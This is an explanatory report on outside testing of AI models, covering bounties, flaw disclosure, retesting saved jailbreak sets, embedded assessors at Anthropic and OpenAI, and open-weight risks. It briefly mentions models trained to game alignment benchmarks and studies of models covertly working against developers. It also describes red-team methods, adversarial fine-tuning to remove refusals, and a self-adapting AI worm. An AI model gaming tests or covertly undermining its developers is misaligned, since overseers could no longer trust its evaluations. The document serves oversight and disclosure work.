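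Bounty hunters have an advantage over contestants working with simulated tools because they can test the product that customers are using that day. But it is hard to decide which findings deserve payment. While a security hole usually either exists or doesn't, a chatbot may give a terrible answer only once in a thousand tries. Paying for single examples can bring in a great many jailbreaks, as it did at DEF CON in 2024. The developer also sets the prizes and judges the claims, so if few reports come in, the model may be good or the prizes may be too small.

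### Coordinated flaw disclosure

In computer security, people who find a flaw often tell the vendor privately and allow time for a fix before publishing. Longpre and Appel want a similar system for AI, but such a system would need three things that mostly don't exist yet.

A standard flaw report would identify the system, give the time of the test, explain how to reproduce the flaw and list the developer's policies that the behavior violates. The time should let the developer work out which version was running. For bad outputs, the report should also include statistics on how often they appear in reply to relevant prompts.

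Testers also need legal protection. Many terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a company that read those words broadly could threaten an honest researcher. Longpre and Appel ask companies to offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against a researcher without evidence that they broke the company's testing rules. GovAI proposes a different safe harbor, which would protect companies that report their own incidents.

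The last is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every company it affects. An attack that works on one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed. But an unfixed flaw is more likely to leak when more companies know about it, and Longpre and Appel acknowledge that early reporting is riskier for these shared flaws.

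Of the ways to involve outsiders, ongoing public reporting comes closest to monitoring, because anyone could report any kind of failure in a live product at any time. A report can even supply one of the two numbers needed to calculate how often a failure occurs. Suppose a report shows that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 4 percent of its replies to a certain kind of question, and one message in 50,000 is that kind of question. The chatbot then gives the dangerous advice 0.8 times per million messages, or 2,400 times a day if it receives 3 billion messages daily. The researcher can't calculate this without the provider's usage monitoring, because only the provider's logs contain the 1 in 50,000 figure.

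### Retesting after each update

The findings of a contest can also become a fixed set of tests that somebody reruns whenever the model changes. The researchers behind the 2025 agent contest built such a set, the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, from high-impact attacks and ran it on 19 models. Making a set like this suitable for retesting takes several steps:

1. Collect the successful attacks and drop near-copies.
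2. Save everything the agent could see during each attack, including its instructions and the simulated files and tools. An attack hidden in an email is useless without the inbox.
3. Write down what counts as success, so that later judges score the same way.
4. Run every attack several times on the version from the contest, to get a baseline.
5. Run the same attacks on each new version and compare the results with the baseline.

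The baseline is necessary because an attack that worked once may fail the next time, even against the same model. Suppose contestants make 10,000 attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of success. About 500 succeed and go into the set. If the organizers run those 500 again on the same model, only about 25 will work. A company that compared the second run with the contest could claim to have stopped 95 percent of the attacks, even though it had changed nothing. Real attacks vary in reliability, so the effect would usually be smaller, but it always makes the developer's defenses look better than they are.

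Because updates can be silent, outsiders also don't know when to retest. They have to test on a schedule, which leads to false alarms. If a tester checked each of the 2025 contest's 44 harmful behaviors separately every week, using the conventional 5 percent threshold, the tester would get about 114 false alarms a year even if the model never changed. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes.

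| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sees the results | Which tests of substitution it helps to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing contest | Sponsors, usually developers and governments | Organizers and sponsors see the attacks, and the public sees what they publish | Speed |
| Bounty | The developer | The developer, and others if its terms allow | Speed, and partly finding the same failures as monitoring |
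| Coordinated disclosure | Researchers give their time, and somebody has to fund the center | The researcher, the center and the affected companies | Speed, finding the same failures, and half of a failure rate |
| Retesting after updates | The provider, a business that uses the model, or an outside tester | Whoever runs the tests, unless they publish | Whether the result applies to the current version |

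### Why a saved test set wears out

Attacks stop being a fair test of a model once its developer trains it to resist them, as the sponsors of the 2025 contest could do with the attacks they received. For example, 30 percent of both the saved attacks and new attacks of the same general kind might work on a model before training, compared with 2 percent of the saved attacks and 24 percent of the new ones afterward. The model would look 15 times as safe when tested on the saved attacks, although new attacks would succeed only a fifth less often.

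It is hard for outsiders to know when this has happened. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the same complaint about the alignment benchmarks companies report, since training may simply have taught the models to game them.

Organizers can withhold some of the attacks from the developer and check whether the model resists them as well as it resists the others. This works for a while, but contestants copy and adapt each other's tricks, so a hidden attack may closely resemble one the developer has seen. And if the developer keeps choosing whichever version scores best on the hidden attacks, it will gradually fit its models to those too. New contests are the natural source of replacement attacks, which is probably the strongest argument for holding them regularly.

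An old set of attacks is still worth rerunning. A good score is weak evidence of safety, but if an attack that failed against the previous model works on the new one, the developer learns that an update broke something.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Contestants and bounty hunters usually see only a model's outputs, but in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outsiders see much more.

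Anthropic went first, giving a team from METR what Anthropic calls employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some safety-relevant information would help attackers or competitors, so evaluators see it instead of the public and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic can't veto what the six METR employees publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for its first assessment, but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

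That assessment took eleven weeks and examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, so readers at least know how much is missing. METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

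Another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had come out two weeks earlier under older terms that let Anthropic veto the entire review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen fewer secrets because they worked only from the company's internal risk report. Deeper access can therefore give reviewers better grounds for their conclusions while leaving the public less able to check them.

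OpenAI's terms have also improved. Under OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers had to submit their work for approval before publishing it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors with more freedom. Their terms differ, as shown by Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

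| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | What it can publish | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers (six people, four months) | Two reports, including what it could not assess | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitors | Its findings, after redactions | The first phase covers only that run |
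| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests (six weeks from early December) | A report under its own editorial control | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI, and OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings as the work progresses | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, provided the delay has a limit.

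Critics say OpenAI promised more. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in September of "employee-like access", and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who find the program much narrower than that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, though they can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

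Transluce has a partial answer to restricted access. It will publish a record of what it asked to see and what OpenAI declined to show it, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Readers can then judge whether the missing material matters, which they can't do with most public exercises.

These assessors could find problems that no public contest would. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. But most of the assessors' work concerns training and internal use, so they may learn little about how a chatbot treats its customers. Several of the arrangements also have end dates, and a six-week arrangement is not much longer than the 2025 agent contest,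 which lasted a month.

An assessment that covers several companies and recurs on a schedule would be closer to monitoring. METR tried a version of this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It designed its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

### Models that nobody can watch

Embedded assessors depend on a company that controls its models. When people download a model and run it themselves, the developer gets no record of what they do. An agent program on someone's laptop may still send its requests to a provider's servers, and then the provider has logs. If the model runs on the laptop too, only the user can see what happens. Weedon points out that by releasing gpt-oss under a license that lets anyone modify it, OpenAI gave up the ability to enforce safeguards or revoke access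 if the models caused harm.

A test result for an open-weight model, however, never goes out of date for the original weights, because no provider can silently update a file on someone else's computer or withdraw it as OpenAI withdraws old versions. Researchers can rerun a test years later, and they can look inside the model without asking permission.

People add tools to the models they download, write their own instructions and train the models further. Kaplan's experiments showed that even harmless training on medical advice can make a model refuse fewer dangerous requests, and people can also train a model specifically to stop refusing. A jailbreak contest on the original model is still informative about people who use it as released, but it reveals very little about criminals with modified copies, because they don't need a jailbreak.

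Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested a version that it had deliberately trained to be as dangerous as possible, a method called adversarial fine-tuning. It wanted to know whether this training could bring the model up to the level that its safety rules class as "High" in areas such as biology or hacking. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results. OpenAI changed the procedure in response and left a better record than most public exercises have, listing which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

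OpenAI asked outsiders to review its experiments rather than repeat them because few organizations outside the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. Volunteers at a weekend event would be even less able to repeat them. Testing before release matters more for downloadable models because they can't be recalled, but a public exercise is badly suited to the most important part of that testing.

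The $500,000 contest involved the public, but OpenAI launched it after releasing the models. OpenAI expected that each new flaw could become "a reusable test". Such tests could help with its next model but could not repair copies people had already downloaded. Giving contestants access through OpenAI's servers a month earlier would have cost little more and could have influenced the decision to release.

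After release, the remaining option is to collect evidence from everyone else who handles the model. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting has to cover every organization between the developer and the person affected, because developers of open-weight models can't observe most incidents. A website that distributes models can post warnings and stop new downloads. A cloud company that runs an open model for customers can investigate complaints, and a business that builds a product on one has its own logs. Security firms and victims can report an attack even if they don't know which model was used.

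This still leaves large gaps. Matias and Zhang cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June 2026 that freely available models can power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads, and nobody running such a worm would report it. Download counts are also a poor denominator, since one copy might answer a million messages and another none.

Matias and Zhang think New York's RAISE Act covers little of this. The act defines the models it covers by the resources used to train them, so a small open model could fall outside the law even when someone has given it access to a bank account and a web browser. They would rather judge risk by how independently an agent acts, where people use it and what tools it has. They also think the act gives some organizations a reason to avoid reporting, and they want the state to make reporting less burdensome and set strong rules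 on conflicts of interest. Such conflicts matter here because a company that sells products built on an open model has little to gain from publicizing the model's failures.

A single exercise is not enough for a model whose weights are published for anyone to modify, because people keep finding better ways to use the same weights. An agent program written a year after release may let the model do things that no tester saw it do. If testers repeated the exercise with the newest tools, hospitals and banks could use the results to prepare for attacks, and the developer could use them to decide whether to publish its next model's weights, although it could not recall the weights it has already published.
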